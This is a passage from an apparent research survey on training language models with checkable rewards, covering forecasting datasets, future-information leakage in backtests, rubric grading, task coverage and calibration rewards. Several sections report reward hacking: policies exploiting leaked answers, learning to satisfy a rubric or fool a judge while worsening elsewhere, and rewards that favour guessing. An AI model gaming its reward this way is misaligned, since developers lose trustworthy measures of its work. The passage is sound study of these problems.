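Chandak and colleagues used past news. Their dataset, OpenForesight, starts from 248,321 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, more than three quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. The question about Ukraine's new prime minister shows how an article becomes a question. Its source is a Guardian live blog from 17 July 2025. (That is after the training period, and the team used Guardian articles from that month for validation, but the steps are the same.)

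1. One language model reads the article and writes up to three questions. Here it asks who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July 2025, and it copies the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, from the article.
2. The same model adds a line of background, which says that parliament is due to vote on a new prime minister. It also writes resolution criteria, which name the source that settles the question (parliament's official announcement), the date, and the form of the answer (a full name).
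3. A second model checks that the article supports the answer, that the question looks forward, and that the answer is unambiguous. If several questions from one article pass, it keeps the best.
4. The second model then looks for hints. If the background had named Svyrydenko as the favourite, it would have had to replace her name with something like "a candidate".
5. A program discards any question whose text still contains the answer.

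Even the finished question reveals to the policy that Ukraine is about to replace its prime minister, which someone reading the news a month earlier might not have expected. A search for the answer's text can't catch a hint like this.

Only 7% of the candidate questions survived:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Three questions from each article | 744,963 |
| Passes the validity check | 295,274 |
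| Best question from its article | 157,260 |
| Text doesn't contain the answer | 150,500 |
| Answer is of an accepted type | 62,279 |
| Resolves after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The team kept only questions with short, non-numeric answers, usually one to three words, which removed 59% of the questions that had reached that stage. They probably excluded numbers because a matching judge can be used to check whether two names refer to the same person, but a forecast of 4.1% unemployment is neither simply right nor simply wrong if the figure turns out to be 4.2%. As a result of the restriction, about 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places. The dataset has almost nothing on how much, how many or how fast, which planners often need to know.

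Removing leaked answers was essential. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without leaked answers improved it, and training on 10,000 questions that passed every filter improved it more. The training set cost about $2,200 to generate, or roughly four cents a question.

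### How good the trained forecaster was

The final model, OpenForecaster, is Qwen3-8B trained on these questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. It forecasts using up to five short extracts from a stored news archive, all published at least a month before the question's resolution date.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than several other large models. The test articles came from five outlets that hadn't supplied any training articles, and a different model from the training judge graded the answers, so learning the training outlets' habits or exploiting the training judge's weaknesses doesn't explain the result.

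News outlets often report events late, which makes some questions too easy. For the test set, the team used a model with web search to find when each event happened, and dropped questions about events that predated the test period. The team didn't check the training questions this way because of the cost. Some of the training extracts therefore probably contain the answer, and those questions reward the model for finding it there rather than forecasting.

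Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2028, so Chandak and colleagues tested whether the model's long-term forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives an event a 30% chance should give a 70% chance to the event not happening. One measure, arbitrage, reflects the guaranteed profit a bettor could make by exploiting contradictions. The main text reports improvements of 44% on this measure and 19% on a second, statistical one, but the appendix shows only 15% and 4%. In the appendix, forecasts for combinations such as "A and B" became much more consistent, but contradictions between forecasts for an event and its opposite grew by 46% on the arbitrage measure. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong, so these results are at best indirect evidence about long-range skill.

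### How the future leaks into a backtest

In a backtest, a model is given a past date and forecasts an event that has resolved since then. This gives results in hours instead of months, but it works only if the model has no information from after that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information reaches the model.

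Forecasters can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it has already been resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question is part of a test in 2025, and therefore already has an answer, can rule out "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same kind of reason.

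Questions written from later news have a different flaw, because news rarely reports what didn't happen. One question in a dataset generated this way asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that beforehand, so its existence suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using such shortcuts.

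Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Removing misdated pages doesn't fully solve this, because today's ranking algorithms reflect what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 ranks the city's virology institute prominently. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also found substantial leakage with ordinary prompting and with unfiltered search.

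The model may have seen the outcome in training, since a developer's stated training cutoff is only approximate. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date instead, because a model can't have trained on anything later. They also warn that the answer to one training question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a model that first trains on who won an election can infer who won the winning party's primary. Chandak and colleagues, however, saw no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

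Developers often look for memorized outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, and this advantage produces the same pattern of scores as memorization.

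A faint memory is enough to inflate a score. Suppose an honest forecast would be $p$, the outcome is $y$, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward the outcome. The Brier loss becomes

$$(1-w)^2 (p-y)^2$$

Suppose a model would forecast 30% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its squared-error loss is 0.49. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, the loss falls to about 0.12, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. To detect this leakage, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in the score exactly at the training cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. They found no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual comparison.

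### Writing questions without knowing the outcome

One way to keep the outcome from influencing the questions is to hide it from the question writer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) chose a past date and had a model write yes-or-no questions using only articles published by then. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and determined the outcomes. The team discarded questions that couldn't be resolved with high confidence, then trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of the rest with the logarithmic score.

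On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, the results were:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained model beat one about seven times its size, but the untrained model was hardly better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. Much of the gain probably came from correcting overconfidence. A calibration error adds at least its square to the Brier score, so the error of 0.218 before training added at least 0.047, and the error of 0.104 after training added at least 0.011. Better calibration might therefore account for about half of the total improvement of 0.068.

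Memorized outcomes could also explain part of the result. The training questions run from July 2024 to January 2025 and the test questions start in February 2025, but Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 without giving an official cutoff date for its training text. By the standard of Paleka and colleagues, that text could cover all of the training events and some of the test events. Chandak and colleagues used the same family of models but tested only on events from May onward. The model scored poorly before it was trained on the questions, which suggests that it had memorized little, though the training might have taught it to use what it had memorized.

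The researchers all work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper links to the company's platform for generating this kind of data. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that it works, which makes independent replication more valuable. They have published the data and model, so others can try to replicate the results.

### Policies that search for their own evidence

In the studies so far, the developer chose which articles the policy would read. A policy that runs its own searches can also learn what to look for, but each search adds a risk of leakage.

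In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions about events that happened after the model's release, and let it search the live web during training. The model could make up to three searches per question, read pages and look up economic data. A blocklist excluded betting sites, a second filter removed pages and lines dated after the forecast, and Claude Haiku then judged whether each remaining result gave away the outcome.

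In the main result, the trained policy beat every leading model the team tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions. A gap of 0.002 is far too small to support a ranking. For the gap to be even twice its standard error, the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores across questions could be no more than about 0.016. Their forecasts would then usually be within about three percentage points of each other, which is unlikely for different models doing their own research. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the lead was 0.007, which is still small for so few questions.

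Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than both models, and the market price scored 0.189. Training did reduce calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and the policy learned to finish nearly all of its forecasts, up from 79%. It also searched less, 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8, which Afifi and colleagues describe as discipline about evidence.

One of their printed examples suggests a less favorable explanation, which is that the trained policy might be searching less because the filters leave it little to find. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, as seen from 11 June. After the filters rejected pages it tried to open, the policy searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions, and its reasoning included the question of what he would do "if elected 2024". It forecast 20%, and no meeting took place. In training,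 a forecast like that would earn a reward of 0.96 out of 1, even though the reasoning behind it was two years out of date.

AlphaBet, the system from Ye and colleagues that forecasts each event on several dates, searches a dated news archive instead of the live web. All of its training events happened after the release of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air. On 230 new events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 (95% confidence interval 0.685 to 0.777) to 0.626 (0.574 to 0.677). For questions with several possible answers, the score runs from 0 (best) to 2. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

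Ye and colleagues also separated better searching from better forecasting. They saved the articles that the policy had found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. These are the Brier scores:

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
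| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did better with the articles from the trained policy, so the policy had learned to find more useful evidence. But this improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Forecasting better from the same articles improved them by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total gain. Part of that improvement appeared even without articles. The untrained model then scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have got by giving every answer the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, apparently because it had learned not to be confident without evidence.

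When the team trained the same base model with the OpenForecaster method, its score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, although it improved on a second benchmark. The method trains on articles selected by someone else, and the trained model searched and read less than the base model, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Skill at using supplied evidence may not carry over to finding it. Even AlphaBet was well behind the market, giving the actual outcome, on (geometric) average, about two thirds of the probability that bettors gave it.

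### Waiting for the answer

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no outcome can leak. The system collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. At 20:00, the model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the searches, reasoning and probabilities until 20:30 the next day, when it collects the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model.

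About 36% of the questions had no outcome available at that time, and the system discarded them. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some sources were slow to publish. Discarding these questions wastes computation and may bias training, since the policy gets less practice at predicting delays if postponed events are missing.

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day on a fixed set of 500 questions. At the observed rate, each model learned from only about 2,600 resolved questions, so the method seems efficient. But all the test questions were from a single day, so many outcomes may have shared a cause, such as the weather or a market movement.

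The FutureWorld policy could also read prediction markets, because the system didn't block them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model with access to human forecasts may copy them. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, every model's score moved close to the market's. Losing access to the price worsened leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. A FutureWorld policy may therefore be learning partly where to find market odds.

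### Grading the research instead of the forecast

Outcomes are an awkward reward because they arrive late and are noisy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does not use them in training. Instead, a judge model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the policy's research without access to the event's outcome. It scores the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes that the policy carries forward, and gives −1 for fabricated facts and other serious violations.

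Chai and colleagues base this argument on 150 forecasts that leading models made on 30 live questions. They checked the reasoning by hand for errors such as overstated evidence, and found that forecasts with errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But these errors could also matter little for accuracy, in which case penalizing them wouldn't help much, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

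Live tests provide better evidence. On 126 Polymarket questions that resolved between 31 August and 5 September 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved in three steps:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 |
| With a tool for condensing its research into notes | 0.193 |
| After fine-tuning on examples of using the tool | 0.162 |
| After reinforcement learning with the rubric, using PPO | 0.147 |
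| Market price | 0.134 |

The rubric training contributed 0.015 of the 0.074 improvement. On ForecastBench, a separate set of 229 live questions, it lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151 (lower is better). With GRPO instead of PPO, the two gains shrank to 0.002 and 0.016. The ablations vary the note-taking tool and the training stages but not the source of the reward, so they don't show whether the model learned more from the rubric than it would have from outcomes.

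Grading with a rubric reintroduces a model judge, which the policy could learn to fool. Forecasting at least makes this detectable, because the policy can still be tested against actual outcomes. If it had only learned to score well with the judge, it would be unlikely to improve on live questions.

### What carries over to other tasks

The clearest benefit outside forecasting is better calibration. After training on OpenForesight, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. This is useful because a system could, for example, decline to answer when its confidence is below 10%. But the improvement may come more from the reward than from the forecasting. Earlier researchers had used an equivalent reward on short-answer questions in other subjects.

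Other skills transfer less reliably, even between kinds of forecast. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, on a scale where higher is better. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised it to 0.086 but didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Han and colleagues, however, found that training on yes-or-no questions also helped with multiple-choice and numerical ones. They also trained their models to search for evidence, which helps with any format.

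Evidence conflicts on whether forecasting teaches a model to reason. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) uses the same general method as *Future-as-Label*. After training, the model started from how often such events occur in far more of its forecasts, and its score for using an explicit forecasting model rose from 0.25 to 0.96. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one policy stopped writing any reasoning partway through training and still received rewards for its answers. Two others started from examples of written reasoning and reached about 71% accuracy. The reasoning stayed coherent in one but kept getting shorter in the other. Models that answered directly did slightly better than both. These results suggest that rewarding the final forecast allows good reasoning but doesn't require it.

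These tests of transfer use exam questions and other forecasts. They don't measure whether a model trained on forecasting would write the hospital a better memo about sepsis alerts, and the calibration results are only modestly encouraging. The memo would probably convey uncertainty more accurately, but it might not cover any more of the considerations that matter.

### Judgements that never resolve

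Long-range questions are hard to use even when some have resolved. A question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as "yes". If a developer collects the long-range questions that have already resolved, most of the answers will be "yes", and the model will learn that dramatic events usually happen. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. This removes the bias, but it also excludes every question whose deadline is still in the future.

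Old questions can't test how well a recent model forecasts ten years ahead. If a question from 2016 asks what will happen by September 2026, and a model's training text runs to early 2026, that text covers almost everything that happened in between, so the model only has to forecast the last few months. A real ten-year test needs either a model with no training text from after 2016 or a ten-year wait. The questions in these studies cover much shorter periods. Afifi and colleagues used 7 to 90 days, and Han and colleagues used a single day.

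Advice has a different problem. As in the sepsis example, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the hospital had chosen differently. A randomized trial can estimate the difference, and a developer could ask the model being trained to predict the trial's published result. But trials cover only choices that somebody is willing to test, and their patients may differ from the hospital's. Most decisions about staffing, strategy or a person's career will never be tested in a trial.

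Some disagreements would remain even if every outcome were known. Two managers could accept the same forecast of lives saved and nurses' hours lost to false alerts and still disagree about whether the system is worth having. A developer could instead ask a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the hospital's board will vote to buy the system, but the model would then be rewarded for predicting the board's decision, even if it was a mistake, rather than for judging what the board should do.

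Chandak and colleagues also leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. An account of how the alert system might fail, and what staff would notice first, could be more useful to the hospital than any single probability. Parts of that account could be turned into separate questions with dates and answers, but those answers wouldn't show whether the account covered the right dangers.

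## How much open-ended work can be converted?

Dated questions about how the alert system might fail would check part of a useful account and miss the rest. Coverage therefore has two components. Breadth is the share of tasks that a conversion can reach at all, and depth is the share of a task's value that the converted version tests. If $s_i$ is the share of requests that are of type $i$, and $d_i$ is the depth for that type (zero if no conversion reaches it), overall coverage is

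$$\sum_i s_i \, d_i$$

If conversions reach 80% of requests but test only a quarter of the value of each, coverage is 20%.

Depth is harder to measure, because nobody has a scale for the value of a memo. It is below 1 even in mathematics, because an answer key doesn't cover style, consistency or length. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a paper on training with erroneous rewards, lists all three as things a developer might also want to reward.

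Breadth also means little without a minimum depth. Almost every request has some feature a program can check, such as whether the response is in the right language, so counting such checks can put breadth near 100%.

### Why survival rates don't measure coverage

Papers on training data often report what share of candidate tasks pass filtering, and the share varies widely. In the previous section, 7% of the news questions passed. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent, found 93.1% of 14,601 programming environments valid. Most of the rest failed a check of their starting state before any agent had touched them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a pipeline at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, succeeded in 40% of its attempts to build working test environments from public code.

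None of these numbers measures how much open-ended work can be converted, because the candidates aren't a sample of what people ask for. The news pipeline generated three questions from each article and kept at most one, so it could keep no more than a third. With ten questions per article, the limit would be 10%, even if the finished dataset were just as large and good. The programming environments did well partly because their makers had designed them to be checkable.

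A question can pass every filter and still test very little of what a reader would want from an analysis of the same news, so the share of questions that survive filtering doesn't measure depth either.

### Exam questions

Su and colleagues found that a simple rule could verify 60.3% of exam questions in mathematics and 45.4% across many subjects. These figures come closer to measuring breadth, but examiners write questions to have definite answers, so exams are unusually easy to check. The share of everyday requests with a single numerical answer is presumably much lower. The percentages also understate how many exam questions can be checked, because the remaining questions have answer keys too, in a longer or less regular form, and a matching judge can use many of them.

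Some exam questions are unsuitable even for a matching judge, so Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their benchmark questions.

### What people actually ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation 3%, so the two fields where RLVR works best accounted for about 7% of what people asked.

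Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up about 77% of messages by mid-2025. Information should be the same for everyone who asks, while guidance depends on the person. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which is seeking information, or for a training plan that suits their goals and fitness, which is practical guidance. A developer can store the qualifying times as a reference answer for checking responses, but no single stored training plan would be right for every runner.

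The shares in this table are from Chatterji and colleagues. The other columns are editorial judgements about which conversion fits best, not results from any study.

| Request (share of messages, mid-2025) | Conversion | What it would check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practical guidance (29%):** tutoring | Exam question with a reference answer | Whether the explanation reaches the right answer | Whether this student understands it |
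| **Practical guidance:** how-to and health advice | Missing step in a manual or guideline | Knowledge of the standard procedure | Fit to the person's circumstances; noticing what they forgot to mention |
| **Practical guidance:** ideas | Choice between two recorded responses | Agreement with past preferences | Whether the model can produce ideas that are new and useful |
| **Seeking information (24%):** specific facts | Match to a reference answer | Whether the stated fact is right | Which other facts the person needed |
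| **Seeking information:** products and recipes | Match on prices, features or quantities | Accuracy of the details | Whether the person will like the result |
| **Writing (24%):** editing, translating, summarising | Questions about the supplied text, or the spy game | Whether the content survives | Tone, emphasis, effect on the reader |
| **Writing:** letters and fiction | Choice between two recorded responses | Agreement with past preferences | Voice, originality, the writing itself |
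| **Multimedia (7%)** | Match to a description of the image | Whether the right objects and words are present | Appearance |
| **Technical help (5%)** | None necessary: run the code or compare the result | Whether it works | Readability; whether it solves the right problem |
| **Self-expression and other (about 11%)** | No obvious one | – | Nearly everything |

Nearly 90% of messages can be converted by the loosest standard, which accepts a check that captures any part of what the person wanted. If the check has to capture most of what they wanted, only technical help, requests for specific facts, and perhaps some tutoring qualify.

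Better checks for the large categories would therefore raise coverage more than perfect checks for the small ones. If every message counts equally, a ten-point gain in depth across the three largest topics would add 7.7 points to coverage, while perfect checks for all technical help would contribute only 5.

Writing may be easier to check than it looks. In about two thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. The output can be partly checked against that text, because names, figures and claims should usually stay the same. When a user requests a new story, there is almost nothing to check it against.

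The usage figures are an incomplete guide to what training should cover. They exclude business plans and programs that call a model directly. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming has been moving to such tools, which may be why technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages in a year. They also cite a finding that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. In ChatGPT, technical help made up just over 10% of work-related messages and writing about 40%.

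Counting messages also gives a recipe the same weight as a week's programming job. Weighting requests by the time they save or the money at stake would probably give code a larger share. It would also give more weight to decisions like the hospital's, where most of the value is hard to check. Nearly half of all messages asked for information or advice to help the user understand something or make a decision, and the value of such a response depends partly on what the user does next.

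### How developers divide the work

Companies have to train one model for all of these requests, and their technical reports show that they mostly choose the reward by the kind of answer key available. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rules for mathematics and code, a model that compares free-form answers with a reference, and a reward model for work without a definite answer. The later reports *Baichuan-M1* (2025, on a medical model), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and *Step 3.5 Flash* describe similar divisions.

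| Report | Rule or program | Model with a reference answer | Model without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | Mathematics with a boxed answer; code with test cases | Questions with free-form answers | Creative writing and similar tasks |
| *Baichuan-M1*, February 2025 | Diagnoses from textbooks and case histories; code | – | Questions with uncertain answers |
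| *Qwen3 Technical Report*, May 2025 | Reasoning, instruction following, format | A range of tasks whose answers need no strict format | A broader range of requests, scored for helpfulness and engagement |
| *Step 3.5 Flash*, February 2026 | Logic, instruction following, code | Science and mathematics; search results | General requests; research reports, with a rubric |

Using a model to match answers to a reference is now common practice. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge that Su and colleagues started with, and both groups chose a model because rules reject correct answers written in unexpected forms. StepFun compared a model-based checker with a rule on science and mathematics questions and found that the model-based checker gave results 2.0% better on average after 450 training steps, close to the gains of up to two points that Ma and colleagues measured for General-Reasoner.

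Part of this breadth comes from choosing questions whose answers are easy to check. StepFun kept only science questions that were unambiguous and had a unique solution. Developers can also use records that a profession already keeps. A case history usually contains the eventual diagnosis, so Baichuan can use that diagnosis as the answer key for a medical question.

For requests without a reference answer, all four developers have a model judge the response instead of converting the task. StepFun's judge compares each response with a fixed one and estimates how likely it is to win. The fixed response is a rival to beat, so a response can score well without resembling it. This kind of training isn't a minor addition. In each round, StepFun sampled 16 responses to each of 256 reasoning prompts and 8 responses to each of 512 prompts judged by preference, which comes to 4,096 responses of each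 kind. (These are settings for a single round, and the number of rounds may have differed.)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be. The developers' choices fit that advice, but they don't show whether conversion would have worked for the remaining requests, because applying a reward model to a new kind of request is easier than designing a converted task for it.

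### The argument from disagreement

For some requests, a better-designed conversion might not help, because competent people disagree about which responses are good. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns this into a mathematical limit. Let $X$ be the request and $Y$ the output that the person wants. The *reliability ceiling* is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

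where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the request, and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty that the request removes. Suppose eight outputs are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the request narrows them down to two, which leaves 1 bit. The ceiling is then 2/3.

Majumdar splits the remaining gap into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

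The resolvable part, $\delta_r$, comes from facts that someone could add to the request. For example, the two remaining outputs might be memos for and against installing the alert system, where the choice depends on whether the hospital has already tested it locally. Adding a sentence about that test closes the gap. The subjective part, $\delta_u$, comes from differences in taste or values that no extra fact settles. In Majumdar's classification, both parts are zero for arithmetic and formal proofs. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have only a resolvable gap, while creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective one.

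He states that if $\delta_u$ is above zero, no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate. A checker receives only the request and the response, so it gives the same verdict whoever is asking. If one manager would accept a memo and another would reject it, that verdict is wrong for one of them.

This reasoning is sound, but Majumdar's proof has a gap, because $\delta_u$ measures differences in what people would write, not in what they would accept. Two novelists might write different stories from the same prompt and each think the other's story is good. Then $\delta_u$ is positive, but a checker that accepts both stories makes no mistakes. Majumdar notes that several acceptable outputs are not the problem, but his condition doesn't exclude this case. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that people disagree about which outputs are acceptable.

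With that correction, the limit covers fewer requests than a label such as "creative writing" suggests. Many people would accept any of a thousand different birthday poems. Users can also resolve some apparent differences in taste by saying what they want, such as a short, blunt letter. Majumdar himself counts such style preferences as information that someone could supply.

Majumdar's evidence that whole categories have different ceilings is suggestive at best. He looked at benchmarks where the leading models' scores are close together, and found that those scores are near the maximum in mathematics but usually well below it in writing. Subjective disagreement could explain this, but so could a judge that can't tell the best models apart, or a scoring scale whose top mark no text would ever get. He acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

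### Does disagreement rule out partial checks?

The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but not a useful one. Suppose a policy writes many memos about the sepsis system. All managers would reject 40% of them, for reasons such as misquoted evidence, and all would accept 20%. They would split evenly on each of the remaining 40%. A fixed checker's verdict on any disputed memo will be wrong for half of the managers, so its average error rate across managers can't be lower than 20%.

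A checker that rejects only the memos everyone rejects would reach that minimum. It accepts every memo that a randomly chosen manager considers good and a third of those the manager considers bad, so $J$, as defined in the section on judge errors, is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The policy gets a strong training signal and learns to stop misquoting the evidence.

A stricter checker could accept only the memos that everyone accepts. It would also be wrong 20% of the time, with a lower $J$ of 0.5. But it would train the policy toward memos that no manager objects to, while the lenient checker rewards disputed and undisputed memos equally. The strict checker might also discourage bold recommendations that divide opinion. Since the two checkers are equally accurate, we can't choose between them by accuracy.

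Conversion can also avoid the disagreement by asking a narrower question, such as how many false alerts the published study found. Once that question is worded precisely, $\delta_u$ is zero and the theorem imposes no limit, but the question has less depth than the original task.

Developers already combine partial checks with judgements of the whole response. In StepFun's training, a response to a general request gets no reward if it contains fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, regardless of the judge's score for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) breaks a task into criteria and uses a program to verify them where possible. Fully and partly verifiable tasks go through the same GRPO training, which reduces to ordinary RLVR when all of a task's criteria are verifiable.

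Training against a valid but partial check can make the whole response worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which strong judges compared a policy trained against a rubric with the original model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original. This happened even with a stronger checker during training, so the checker's mistakes alone can't explain it. The policy had improved on the listed criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out.

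This risk probably depends on how the reward uses a partial check. If the reward rises with every checkable point in a response, the policy has an incentive to add such points at the expense of everything else. A veto such as StepFun's creates no incentive beyond avoiding the fault. However, it doesn't rank the responses that pass, so the reward needs another signal for that.

Majumdar advises companies to automate the parts of a task that have definite answers and leave the subjective part to a person. A hospital manager can do that for one memo, but training at StepFun's scale would require 4,096 human verdicts per round, which helps explain why developers use a reward model to judge the subjective part.

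## What do converted tasks teach wrongly or leave out?

Majumdar advises companies to automate the definite parts of a task, but a company that does so still has to ask how training on those parts affects the rest. Even if the checker never makes a mistake, training on converted tasks can shorten responses, penalise valid alternatives and push forecasts to extremes. It can also reward guesses and bad reasoning, and what the model learns may not carry over to the longer work that people wanted it to do.

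### Why guessing pays

Suppose someone asks the model for a figure from a sepsis study, and its best guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing gets 0.2 on average and "I don't know" always gets 0. In a group of four responses with one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know", GRPO reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the honest response as much as the wrong ones, even though the checker graded all four correctly.

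A penalty for wrong answers would make guessing less rewarding. At a penalty of 0.25, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right breaks even, since 0.2 × 1 equals 0.8 × 0.25. But the developer has to set the penalty in advance, and the right size depends on how much an error harms the user.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. This is the Brier reward that Chandak and colleagues later used for forecasts. The one-in-five guess receives an average reward of 0.04 if the policy reports 20% confidence and −0.60 if it reports 100%. Guessing still gets slightly more reward than not answering, but only if the policy reports its low confidence. A user can then ignore any answer below a chosen confidence.

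The choice of score matters more here than it did for forecasts. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer would earn less than 0 on average unless it had at least about a 65% chance of being right. The policy would then earn the most by deliberately answering most hard questions wrongly. The Brier penalty avoids this because the average reward for an honest answer always rises with its chance of being right.

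Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts in two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the policy often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the trained policies on six other collections, from trivia to graduate-level science:

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
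|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again stayed about the same.

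Damani and colleagues say that ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correctness, hurts calibration, but it did so only on the tests other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, probably just because the policy was right more often rather than because its stated confidence became more accurate. On both sets of tests, the policy's calibration error equals its rate of wrong answers, which is what a policy would get by claiming nearly 100% confidence every time.

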